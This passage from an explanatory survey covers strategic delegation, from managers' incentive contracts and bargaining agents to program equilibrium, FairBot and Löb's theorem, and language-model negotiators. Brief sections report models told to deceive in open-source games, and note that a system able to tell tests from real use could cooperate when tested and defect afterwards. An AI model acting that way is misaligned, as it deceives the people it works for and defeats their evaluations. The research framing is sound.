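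She can get the same result with a bonus. In the model that Fershtman and Judd (1987) present in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, owners first choose contracts that reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue, and managers then compete knowing each other's contracts. Without costs, profit and revenue are the same, so our example needs a bonus for each box sold. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) use this version in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*. The bonus doesn't raise the manager's expected pay, because the owner lowers his fixed salary to match. If the bonuses are k₁ and k₂, the stallholder's manager sells

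q₁ = (12 + 2k₁ − k₂)/3,

and the same formula with the bonuses exchanged gives q₂. If the stallholder alone pays a bonus, her best choice is 3, which again leads to sales of 6 and 3 boxes. If her rival pays k₂, her best bonus is 3 − k₂/4, so both owners are playing a best response when each pays 2.4. Each manager then sells 4.8 boxes at a price of 2.4, and each owner earns 11.52.

| Stallholder's profit, rival's profit | Rival pays no bonus | Rival pays 2.4 |
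|---|---|---|
| Stallholder pays no bonus | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| Stallholder pays 2.4 | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

Each owner earns more by paying the bonus, whatever the other does, but both earn less when they both pay it than when neither does. The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although their customers benefit from the lower price.

Fershtman and Judd acknowledge that other contracts could avoid this. If owners could order a fixed number of boxes, both ordering 4 would also be an equilibrium, because neither owner could then influence the other's manager. They think owners would prefer that equilibrium if they knew demand in advance. When demand is uncertain, however, owners want managers who can adapt to it, and such managers will also react to a rival's contract. The incentive to distort a manager's pay disappears as the number of competing firms grows, and a monopolist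 has no such incentive.

John Vickers had obtained a related result in 1985 for owners who tie a manager's pay to profit relative to the rival's. In the umbrella market, if each owner chooses how heavily to penalise their manager for the rival's profit, each manager sells 4.5 boxes and each owner earns 13.5.

Delegation can also help both owners. When firms sell slightly different goods and compete on price, a firm does best to raise its price when its rival does. Fershtman and Judd found that each owner then wants a manager who keeps prices high. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, give an example in which the number of units a firm sells is 8 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price. If managers maximise their own firm's profit, both charge 6.67 and earn 44.4. If owners can also make managers care about the rival's profit, each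 owner has her manager put a weight of 0.4 on the rival's profit and 0.6 on her own firm's. Both firms then charge 12 and earn 67.2, which leaves their customers worse off.

### Bargaining through a stubborn agent

When two people with the same interest in money divide 10 units under Nash's rule, each gets 5. Suppose one of them sends a delegate with instructions to refuse anything less than 7. If the other side sees and believes these instructions, it can choose only between 3 and nothing, so it accepts 3. But if both sides send such delegates, their demands add up to 14, which is more than the 10 available, and both get nothing.

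| First side's share, second side's share | Second delegate is flexible | Second delegate refuses less than 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First delegate is flexible | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| First delegate refuses less than 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, whereas the owners with their sales bonuses were in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A side gains from sending a stubborn delegate only if the other side sends a flexible one. In the mixed equilibrium, each side sends a stubborn delegate with probability 0.4, talks fail 16% of the time, and each side gets 4.2 on average.

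A delegate without fixed instructions can also win more if he is less averse to risk than his principal. Suppose two bargainers are dividing 10, and both are averse to risk, with utilities equal to the square root of the money they get. Nash's rule gives them 5 each. If one side sends an agent who is indifferent to risk, the rule maximises x × √(10 − x), where x is that side's share, and that side gets 6.67. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that, under this rule, each side does best to appear indifferent to risk whatever the other side does. If both do so, they each get 5 again.

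Both principals can lose by delegating when there is more than one good to divide. Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, studied two principals who choose agents to bargain over two goods. He used Nash's bargaining rule and assumed that each agent gets zero utility if there is no deal. In his leading case, unless the principals' tastes are identical, both send agents whose tastes differ from their own. One principal may gain at the other's expense, but often both do worse than if they had bargained in person, because the agents divide the goods to suit their own tastes. The principals can't both gain, because bargaining in person would already have led to a Pareto optimal outcome.

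### Delegates who decide what happens if talks fail

Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, gives delegates control over the disagreement point. Each of two countries has one unit of resources to divide between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both countries, such as lower carbon emissions. If the countries put x₁ and x₂ into the public good, a citizen of the first country has a utility of

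x₁ + x₂ + θ ln(1 − x₁),

where θ is that citizen's taste for the private good. If she could decide for her country alone, she would put 1 − θ into the public good, ignoring the benefit to the other country. Two negotiators with the same θ would agree that each country should put in 1 − θ/2.

In each country, a principal appoints a fellow citizen to negotiate. The agents get a flat wage, so they care about the outcome only as citizens. Their agreement is binding and follows Nash's rule. Under what Segendorff calls weak delegation, the principals decide what their own countries will do if talks fail. Under strong delegation, the agents decide. He calculates the results for two principals who both have a θ of 0.2:

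| Arrangement | Negotiators' θ | Each country's share for the public good | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals negotiate in person | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.3395 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.3268 |
| No negotiation | – | 0.80 | 1.2781 |
| Strong delegation | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.2227 |

Under strong delegation, the choice of agent is a threat. If talks fail, an agent with a θ of 0.5 will contribute only 0.5 to the public good, while his principal would have contributed 0.8. The other country's agent has more to lose from failure and so concedes more. But both principals appoint such agents, who agree on less of the public good than the principals would have provided without negotiating, and both principals end up worse off than if there had been no talks.

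Segendorff proves that weak delegation always leaves both principals better off than no talks, because each can represent herself. At least one principal still does worse than if both had negotiated in person. Strong delegation leaves both worse off than no talks, provided the principals don't randomise and don't want agents with the most extreme tastes available. He concedes that the results depend on his choice of utility function.

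In his second essay, the principals also choose how much power to give their agents. In equilibrium they hand over all of it, including control of what happens if talks fail, which they could have kept to protect themselves.

### Visible and secret instructions

These strategies work only if the other side knows about them. If the stallholder secretly orders her manager to bring 6 boxes, the rival's manager still brings 4, so the price falls to 2 and she earns 12 instead of 16. She therefore has no reason to give such an order, and the rival has no reason to expect one.

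Katz (1991) proved in *Game-Playing Agents* that delegation through secret contracts leaves the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged under two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and the two must have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions usually fail, and that ordinary incentive pay may then work as a commitment by accident. For example, if managers generally need a sales bonus to work hard, a rival who hasn't seen a manager's contract can still expect him to sell aggressively.

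Sometimes the other side can see that there is a delegate but not what his contract says. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer can keep 5 and offer 1, or keep 1 and offer 5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who decides for herself would accept 1, so the proposer offers 1. She can instead hire an agent to decide for her under one of two contracts. The weak contract pays him for accepting either offer, while the tough contract pays him only for accepting the high offer or refusing the low one.

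A proposer who sees the tough contract makes the high offer. If he sees the agent but not the contract, he makes the low offer when he thinks the chance of a weak contract is more than one in five. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he should expect the tough contract, because hiring an agent costs money and a responder who wanted to accept any offer could do so herself for free. They prove a similar result for a broad class of games with sequential moves, assuming that hiring is cheap, only one side can delegate, and nobody can renegotiate the contract.

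Evidence from real companies also suggests that visibility matters. Potters and Yang report a 2018 study by Matthew Bloomfield of executive pay in industries where companies compete on quantity. Revenue-based pay became more common as these industries became more concentrated, but only after new rules forced companies to disclose executives' contracts. Potters and Yang warn that such data can be hard to interpret, because pay may affect competition as well as respond to it.

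Visible contracts can also support cooperation. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that, for any Pareto optimal outcome of the original game, there are publicly known contracts that make it the only equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats. In the umbrella market, one such outcome is for each manager to bring 3 boxes. The price is then 6 and each owner earns 18, as much as the stallholder earned when she alone committed to 6 boxes.

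Owners end up with 11.52 each because their contracts can reward managers only for their own firm's profit and sales. The wider set of contracts that Fershtman and colleagues allow can make cooperation stable, but firms may not be free to use them. Fershtman and Judd note that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits could be illegal because it would help firms collude.

### Changing the instructions later

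Even visible instructions are unconvincing if the principal can change them. Once the rival's manager has settled on 3 boxes, the stallholder would like her own manager to bring 4.5 instead of 6, which would raise her profit from 18 to 20.25. If the rival's manager foresees this change, he will not cut back to 3. The delegate who refuses less than 7 is unconvincing for the same reason. If the other side holds out for an equal split, his principal would rather take 5 than let the talks fail. Segendorff's strong delegation therefore requires that an agent be hard to overrule. His example is a president whose decision the public could reverse only through mass protests and a political crisis.

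*Commitments with Third Parties* considers the case where the principal, agent and opponent can all keep talking after the principal and agent sign a contract. The three can then bargain again, and the principal never does better than she would without an agent. To gain from the contract, she must be able to break off contact with her agent or stop him from talking to the opponent.

*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies a Cournot market in which owners can see and revise contracts before these become common knowledge and the managers start to compete. Because of this timing, the contracts remain useful as commitments, and the owners can use them to agree on less competition. The disagreement point is the profit each owner would get from ordinary strategic delegation, which is 11.52 in the umbrella market. The owners could instead agree on contracts that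 give each of them 18.

### What people do in the laboratory

Huck and colleagues tested the sales bonus with 72 students in Berlin, half of them playing owners and half managers. Over 15 rounds, each owner chose between a contract that rewarded profit and one that added the bonus, and both managers saw both contracts. The market matched the umbrella example, but with quantities and prices five times as large. In theory, every owner should have offered the bonus, but owners offered it only 16% to 27% of the time, depending on how the experimenters matched firms and how often managers chose their output.

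The managers' behaviour explains why. On the scale of the umbrella example, a manager with the only bonus should have sold 5.6 boxes and the other should have cut back to 3.2. On average, the managers with a bonus sold between 4.8 and 5.3, and those without one sold between 4.1 and 4.6. The managers without a bonus gave up some of their pay to resist an aggressive competitor, which Huck and colleagues attribute to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Because of this resistance, an owner earned more by rewarding profit alone, whatever the other owner did.

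Potters and Yang got a different result with 180 participants in Tilburg. Their principals could choose any weight from 0 to 2 for their own payoff in the agent's objective, and the rival's payoff got 1 minus that weight. A weight above 1 makes an agent willing to hurt the rival. In a game like quantity competition, theory predicted an average weight of 1.4, and the principals chose 1.38. They earned 64.5 on average, less than the 73.5 predicted if all agents shared their principals' goals. Agents at a disadvantage again resisted, but not enough to make aggressive incentives clearly unprofitable.

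In a game like price competition, the predicted weight was 0.6, which would have made agents cooperative. The principals instead chose 1.19 on average and earned 44.6, below the predicted 67.2. The agents cooperated more than their incentives warranted, so the principals had less need to encourage cooperation. The experiment therefore produced the harmful kind of strategic delegation, as predicted, but not the helpful kind. *Strategic delegation in experimental duopolies with endogenous incentive contracts* reports another experiment, in which managers' output did not respond to the type or terms of their contracts.

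A hidden contract may also make a delegate look weak. In *Strategic Delegation* (2001), Fershtman and Gneezy had people play a game in which one side proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. Responders who used a delegate with a hidden contract got less, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a poor offer. Koçkesen and Ok's argument would suggest the opposite. Proposers got more by using a delegate, even though the delegate did not commit them to anything, so delegation can help for reasons other than commitment.

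### Language models that negotiate for people

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested AI delegates with 243 people, who played three bargaining games in groups of three. Depending on the game, they could use an advisor that suggested proposals, a coach that commented on their own proposals, or a delegate that acted for them. On each turn, they decided privately whether to use the AI.

The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own proposals did. In the advisor and coach games, however, people often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions and made the kinds of trades they would have made without it. The delegate did better because nobody filtered its proposals. The estimated gain from delegating was about one and a half times the gain from only having a delegate available, but the evidence for an individual gain was only suggestive. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation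 Outcomes* (2026) notes in its review of such experiments that people still preferred the advisor, which left them in control.

This advantage came from the quality of the AI's proposals, not from commitment. People chose privately whether to use the delegate, so their opponents could not see a commitment to respond to.

Giving a language model different goals may also have less effect than the economic models predict. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over several issues at once. When told what the other side valued, the models represented it accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They often made concessions without getting what mattered most to them in return, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring the models to state what they wanted in exchange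 for each concession made individual turns look more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. In Jones's and Segendorff's economic models, principals choose agents for their preferences, which helps only if the agents turn those preferences into better bargains.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which principals used AI delegates and results still varied substantially from one principal to another. An opponent who knows which model a person uses may therefore still not know how it will bargain. A delegate can also undermine its own commitment by revealing its user's limits, as GPT-5.5 did in the rental negotiation. Software can work as a commitment only if the other side can reliably learn how it will act, for example by reading its source code.

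## Delegating to programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only commitment that would help Tanya is to stay silent if and only if Cinque does. She can make this commitment by delegating to a program whose source code he can read.

In a program game, each player of an ordinary game submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and picks an action, and the players get the payoffs of the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces such games back to work by Preston McAfee in 1984. In this literature, staying silent in the prisoner's dilemma is called cooperating and confessing is called defecting.

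### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose Tanya and Cinque both submit this program: if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect. Each program finds a copy of itself and cooperates, so both players get 2. If Cinque submits anything else, Tanya's program defects and he gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, although cooperating is a dominated action in the original game.

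Many other outcomes are equilibria too. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem. A set of expected payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by choosing their actions, possibly at random, and each player gets at least as much as the others could hold that player down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. Tanya could submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time if Cinque's program always cooperates, and that defects if it doesn't. She would average 2.4 and he would average 1.2, and he would still have no reason to submit anything else. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

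The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example in which two AI assistants must agree on a time for their principals to meet. The first principal gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, the second gets the reverse, and both get 1 from slot 3. If the assistants name different slots, the principals don't meet and both get nothing. Suppose each principal expects the other to send a program that insists on its own principal's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always names the other principal's favourite. The best reply is a program that always names one's own favourite. Both principals send such a program, so they never meet. The programs can read each other's code, but each principal has already chosen a program based on a mistaken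 guess about the other's.

Exact matching is also fragile. If Cinque's program has one extra space, or reads "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", the two programs defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A list of approved programs would help a little, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. Looser textual checks are easy to fool, because a program can contain the required text and defect anyway. Filan (2026), in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program containing a phrase that promised cooperation.

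### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues instead have the program reason about what its opponent will do. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, settles which one occurs. It applies to systems that can express basic arithmetic, and therefore statements about their own proofs. For any statement, if such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove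 the statement itself.

A consistent system cannot prove "if provable, then true" for every statement. If it proved this for the statement 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable in it. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

Now let A be the statement that Tanya's FairBot cooperates with Cinque's, and B the statement that Cinque's cooperates with Tanya's. Write □A for "A is provable". The argument has four steps:

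1. Tanya's program cooperates if it finds a proof that Cinque's will, so □B implies A. Likewise, □A implies B.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. Putting these together, □(A and B) implies A and B. Anyone who has read the two programs can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on how either program is written, and the two can use different proof systems if these have enough in common. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds when each program checks only proofs up to some maximum length. The two limits can differ, but both must be high enough.

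The proof does not depend on cooperation being good for the players. In Filan's interview, Caspar Oesterheld, who has written several papers on program equilibrium, points out that if the labels of the two actions were swapped, the programs would defect. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect sounds more generous than FairBot, but when it meets itself, the same four steps prove that both copies defect.

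*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets FairBot. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Swapping the two words throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so one program's search succeeds exactly when the other's does, and they must take opposite actions. No program can exploit FairBot, so FairBot defects, while the generous-sounding program cooperates and gets 0. A computer checked this proof along with the rest of the paper's theory.

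FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets a payoff of 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. The extra proof needs a stronger proof system because FairBot defects against a defector when its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and proving that the search fails requires assuming that the original proof system is consistent.

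No program, including PrudentBot, is the best choice against every opponent. For any program, one can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the opponent's move, but two such programs would run each other forever. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's code against its own and copies the opponent's move.

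If both players submit this program, Tanya's runs Cinque's, which runs Tanya's, and so on, until one of them happens to cooperate without running anything. Each earlier program then copies the cooperation of the one it ran, so the two programs always cooperate. The chain contains 1/ε programs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1.

If ε is too large, defecting pays. An unconditional defector gets 3 with probability ε, when the program cooperates at once, and 1 otherwise, when the program runs it and copies its defection. Cooperating gives 2, so defecting doesn't pay if

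3ε + 1 × (1 − ε) ≤ 2,

which means that ε can be at most 1/2. A program that defects only some of the time does no better, because with these payoffs its average changes in proportion to how often it defects. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses payoffs of 4, 3 and 1 in place of 3, 2 and 1, which gives a limit of 2/3.

Oesterheld also proved that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. The simulating program cooperates if FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will, so Löb's theorem applies again. PrudentBot also cooperates with the simulating program if PrudentBot tolerates an opponent that cooperates with defectors with probability ε.

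| Program | With itself | With a reworded copy | With an unconditional cooperator | With an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulation | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability ε |

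Simulation is harder with three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2 × (1 − ε) more on average. This is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the simulations multiply and may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which fix the depth of the simulation in advance. Each simulated program gets a shorter list of these numbers than the program that runs it, so every chain stops. Simulation-based programs that share random numbers in this way can reach any payoffs in the folk theorem that give every player strictly more than the minimum. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs of the kind they consider can reach all the payoffs that exact matching can.

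### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots because they act on what they prove, and so make it true. It becomes an obstacle when a proof must show something about the rest of the world. Suppose the stallholder's ordering program might hand over to a successor that will place any order it can prove safe for the stall. Before handing over, the program tries to prove, for every possible order, that the order is safe if the successor can prove it safe.

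If both programs use the same proof system, this is again the claim "if provable, then true". By Löb's theorem, the program can prove that claim only for orders it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to work through every order in advance, and as Filan remarks, a program that could do that would have little reason to write a successor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013, and Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares continued the work. Löb's theorem means that a program can't give a general proof of the reliability of anything that reasons as powerfully as it does, but this doesn't suggest that the successor is unsafe.

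One partial remedy is to use a weaker successor. Adding to a proof system the assumption that everything it proves is true creates a stronger system, which can be used to justify trusting the original but not itself. A program that starts with ten such assumptions, stacked one on another, can approve a line of ten successors, each with one fewer. The line then ends, and each program in it can prove less than the one before, although people usually want a successor to be more capable.

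Another approach is to limit the length of the successor's proofs. Duclaux and colleagues note that a system can prove, for any fixed length, that none of its own proofs up to that length ends in a contradiction. But this proof must be at least as long as some fixed power of the limit, and nobody knows whether one of about the same length as the limit exists. The same unsolved problem affects some games between programs, where FairBot's action can depend on whether it can prove, within its own limit, that an opponent's equally long search will fail.

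A program can also settle for less than proof, as the logical inductors described earlier do when they come to trust their later selves.

### Language models as readers and authors

Until recently, researchers had to write the programs in these games by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write them. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Models had more trouble with strategies that made random choices.

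They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against one another. Each match had ten rounds, and after each match each copy could read its opponent's program and revise its own. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated evolution of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which successful types became more common, populations of honest copies and populations of deceivers were both stable. In a game about collecting coins, the copies told only to maximise their payoff took over.

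This is only weak evidence for program equilibrium, because players who meet for ten rounds can sustain cooperation without reading any code, by rewarding and punishing each other's past moves. The models' programs moved toward this approach, examining the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, mostly copying the opponent's previous move.

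In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) tested single encounters between strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all. Each strategy is a short document of instructions for making this decision after reading the other player's document. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 applied nine strategies to one another, with each taking both roles. The winner shared with exactly those that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking came last because only the always-sharing strategy gave it anything. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made the same decision as Opus in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings, respectively.

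When two copies of the winning strategy meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their instructions. Löb's theorem settles which outcome occurs for FairBot, but here the judge chose sharing. Glass concedes that this choice came from the judge's disposition, not from the strategies, so a different judge might have chosen otherwise.

The tournament also gives a reason for PrudentBot's harshness. When no defectors are around, unconditional cooperators do as well as conditional ones and can become common, and defectors can then exploit them. One of Glass's strategies prevents this by taking from anyone who shares with defectors. Another protects the unconditional cooperators by taking from anyone who would take from them. These two strategies punish each other. In Glass's simulations with strong selection, the unconditional cooperators ended up almost extinct in about 80% of runs from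 random starting populations and protected in the rest.

### Whether real systems are legible enough

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations. Modern AI systems also get their behaviour from large neural networks, and Cooper and colleagues think it may be impossible to prove much about what such a network will do. Filan and Oesterheld prefer to treat the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about the other agent, but it is uncertain whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs that fall short of proof.

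Simulation works even on a program that nobody understands, but it requires a complete copy of the opponent and enough computing power to run it. The opponent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. Otherwise, it will cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game, and get a payoff of 3.

Duclaux and colleagues consider games in which each player can always replace their program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. They prove that if the players don't randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an AI system on sample cases therefore deters defection only if the system can't distinguish the tests from real use.

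Programs can sometimes cooperate without full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, each with only a partial signal of which program it was facing. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full information. When the required probability was 0.8 and the signal reflected the opponent's behaviour, every population ended in defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, and in full cooperation if it removed 48%. When the required probability was 0.5, removing 14% was enough. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen, but the results suggest that cooperation can appear suddenly as agents learn more about each other.

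A model can write a short program that makes the decision, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, so that nobody has to read a neural network. The other side can then read the program to learn what it will do, provided that its owner can't run a different one instead. The researchers guaranteed this in their experiments. Real parties need another guarantee, such as a contract that executes automatically on a blockchain.

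The parties must also want their programs to be read. Oesterheld notes that firms that trade shares by computer keep their programs secret, because one side's gain is largely the other's loss. Openness can hurt a party even when both sides could gain from a deal. If a program's code shows that it will give way to a stubborn opponent, the other side has a reason to send a stubborn program.

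## Fair offers and threats between delegated programs

If a program never concedes to stubborn opponents, nobody has a reason to send one against it, but it also fails to reach a deal with any it meets. The LessWrong series *Delegative Decision Theory* recommends conceding some of the time, with a probability low enough to make stubbornness unprofitable. A pseudonymous writer called StrivingForLegibility wrote the series of eighteen posts and published the last on 30 January 2024.

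### Choosing a procedure

The series starts from the fact that no program can choose rationally in every decision problem. Suppose a principal pays an agent for answering correctly whether some computer program will ever stop running. A perfectly rational agent would always answer correctly, because that pays more, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program. The practical question is therefore which imperfect program a rational principal would send.

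The limit hardly matters for ordering umbrellas, but it matters more when programs read one another, because predicting what an arbitrary program will do is as hard as predicting whether it will stop. Designers can avoid this problem by writing programs that are easy to predict.

One way to make a delegate predictable is to write its decisions down in advance. *How Emergency Medicine Solves the Alignment Problem* (StrivingForLegibility, 2023) uses ambulance crews as an example. Emergency medical technicians act for a medical director by following if-then rules, rather than working out for themselves what would be best for the patient. In Alameda County, California, these rules fill 186 pages. Each rule lists the conditions that call for a treatment and those that forbid it. For example, a technician gives chest compressions to a patient who is unresponsive, not breathing and without a pulse,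 unless a relative produces a valid order not to resuscitate. Technicians may use only the treatments on a fixed list, and they call the director about cases the rules don't cover. If nobody answers, they keep to the list.

This combines two arrangements from earlier sections, a set of permitted actions and an advisor for unfamiliar situations. It works as long as somebody can judge the treatments beforehand. One reader objected that a system with far more medical knowledge than its directors would think of treatments whose side effects they could not assess. StrivingForLegibility replied that such a system could propose treatments for others to test and approve, as researchers do now. People would stay in control, but patients would have to wait for approval.

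A manual also gives less protection against an opponent who has read it and is looking for gaps. In a negotiation, choosing the rules is a strategic move, and *Delegative Decision Theory* proposes a way to compare such choices. Each participant writes down a decision procedure. Somebody then picks a game at random, fills each role with a randomly drawn procedure, and reports the results to the participants. A good procedure should do well when everybody uses it and remain competitive against different ones.

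Suppose two players divide 10 units, with one making a single offer that the other accepts or refuses. A procedure that always offers half and accepts anything passes the first test, since everyone gets 5 if everyone uses it. It fails the second because a newcomer who offers next to nothing gets almost 10 as proposer and 5 as responder. The newcomer averages about 7.5, while the others average about 2.5 when they meet it.

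### The logical handshake

For programs that can read one another, the series proposes a logical handshake. Each program contains a ranking of outcomes by how good they are for everyone together, which the series calls a social choice theory. The programs then go through three steps:

1. Each checks that the other has the same ranking.
2. Each finds the combination of policies that comes out on top.
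3. Each checks that the other will play its part in that combination. If so, it plays its own part, and otherwise it plays a fallback, such as its part of a good Nash equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs rank joint silence first and use confession as the fallback. If Cinque sends a program that will not stay silent, Tanya's program confesses, so he gets 1 instead of the 3 he hoped for. FairBot produces the same result, but its choice depends on how the actions are labelled, whereas a handshake targets the top-ranked outcome.

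A handshake can also achieve outcomes that a shared signal, such as a traffic light, cannot. In Chicken, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves. Each would then average 2, compared with 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium, and the driver chosen to swerve would have no reason to refuse. But no signal gives Tanya a reason to stay silent, because she still gains by confessing if Cinque obeys it. The handshake removes that gain, because Cinque's program would detect from her program's code that it was going to confess.

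If only two of three programs have the same ranking, those two can still act together. If each program has two policies, the pair is in effect a single player with four joint policies, facing a third program with two.

*Counterfactual Mechanism Networks*, the last post in the series, lists what a simple handshake needs. The programs must model one another accurately, have the same ranking, and be able to find the best combination of policies, which all of them must prefer to what they would get without a deal. The same ranking is the hardest of these to guarantee when different people write the programs. In the ferry example, one programmer might give the last place to the passenger who values it more, while another might toss a coin. If the check demands identical rankings, even a small difference sends both programs to the fallback, just as an extra space character in the code stops two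 programs that look for exact copies of themselves from recognizing each other.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Programs that rank outcomes differently have to bargain. Suppose again that a proposer makes one offer to split a pie of 10, and both sides get nothing if the responder refuses. In standard game theory, the responder should accept even 0.01, since it is better than nothing, so the proposer offers no more than that.

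Eliezer Yudkowsky described a different rule in his online novel *Project Lawful*. The responder first decides what split would be fair and accepts any offer that gives her at least her fair share. She accepts a worse offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer expects less than his own fair share. If 5 is fair and the proposer wants to keep 6, the probability must satisfy

6p < 5,

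so she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. If she accepts 80% of the time, he expects 4.8 and would have done better to offer half.

| Proposer keeps | Highest chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | just under 83% | just under 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | just under 71% | just under 5 | 2.14 |
| 9 | just under 56% | just under 5 | 0.56 |

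A responder who refused every offer below 5 would also give the proposer a reason to offer half, but she would get nothing from a proposer who offered less. She could instead make 5 the proposer's best offer by accepting with a probability equal to the share offered, but she would then refuse half of all fair offers.

The rule is a commitment. Once an offer of 4 is on the table, the responder would do better to take it, so the proposer must believe that her program will sometimes refuse. He must also be nearly certain of it, because the penalty is so small. If her program accepts a split of 6 to 4 80% of the time and he thinks there is a chance q that she will instead accept anything, he gains by keeping 6 whenever

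6q + 4.8 × (1 − q) > 5,

which is when q is more than 1/6. A lower chance of acceptance would deter proposers who are less sure, but it would cost her more whenever one went ahead anyway.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

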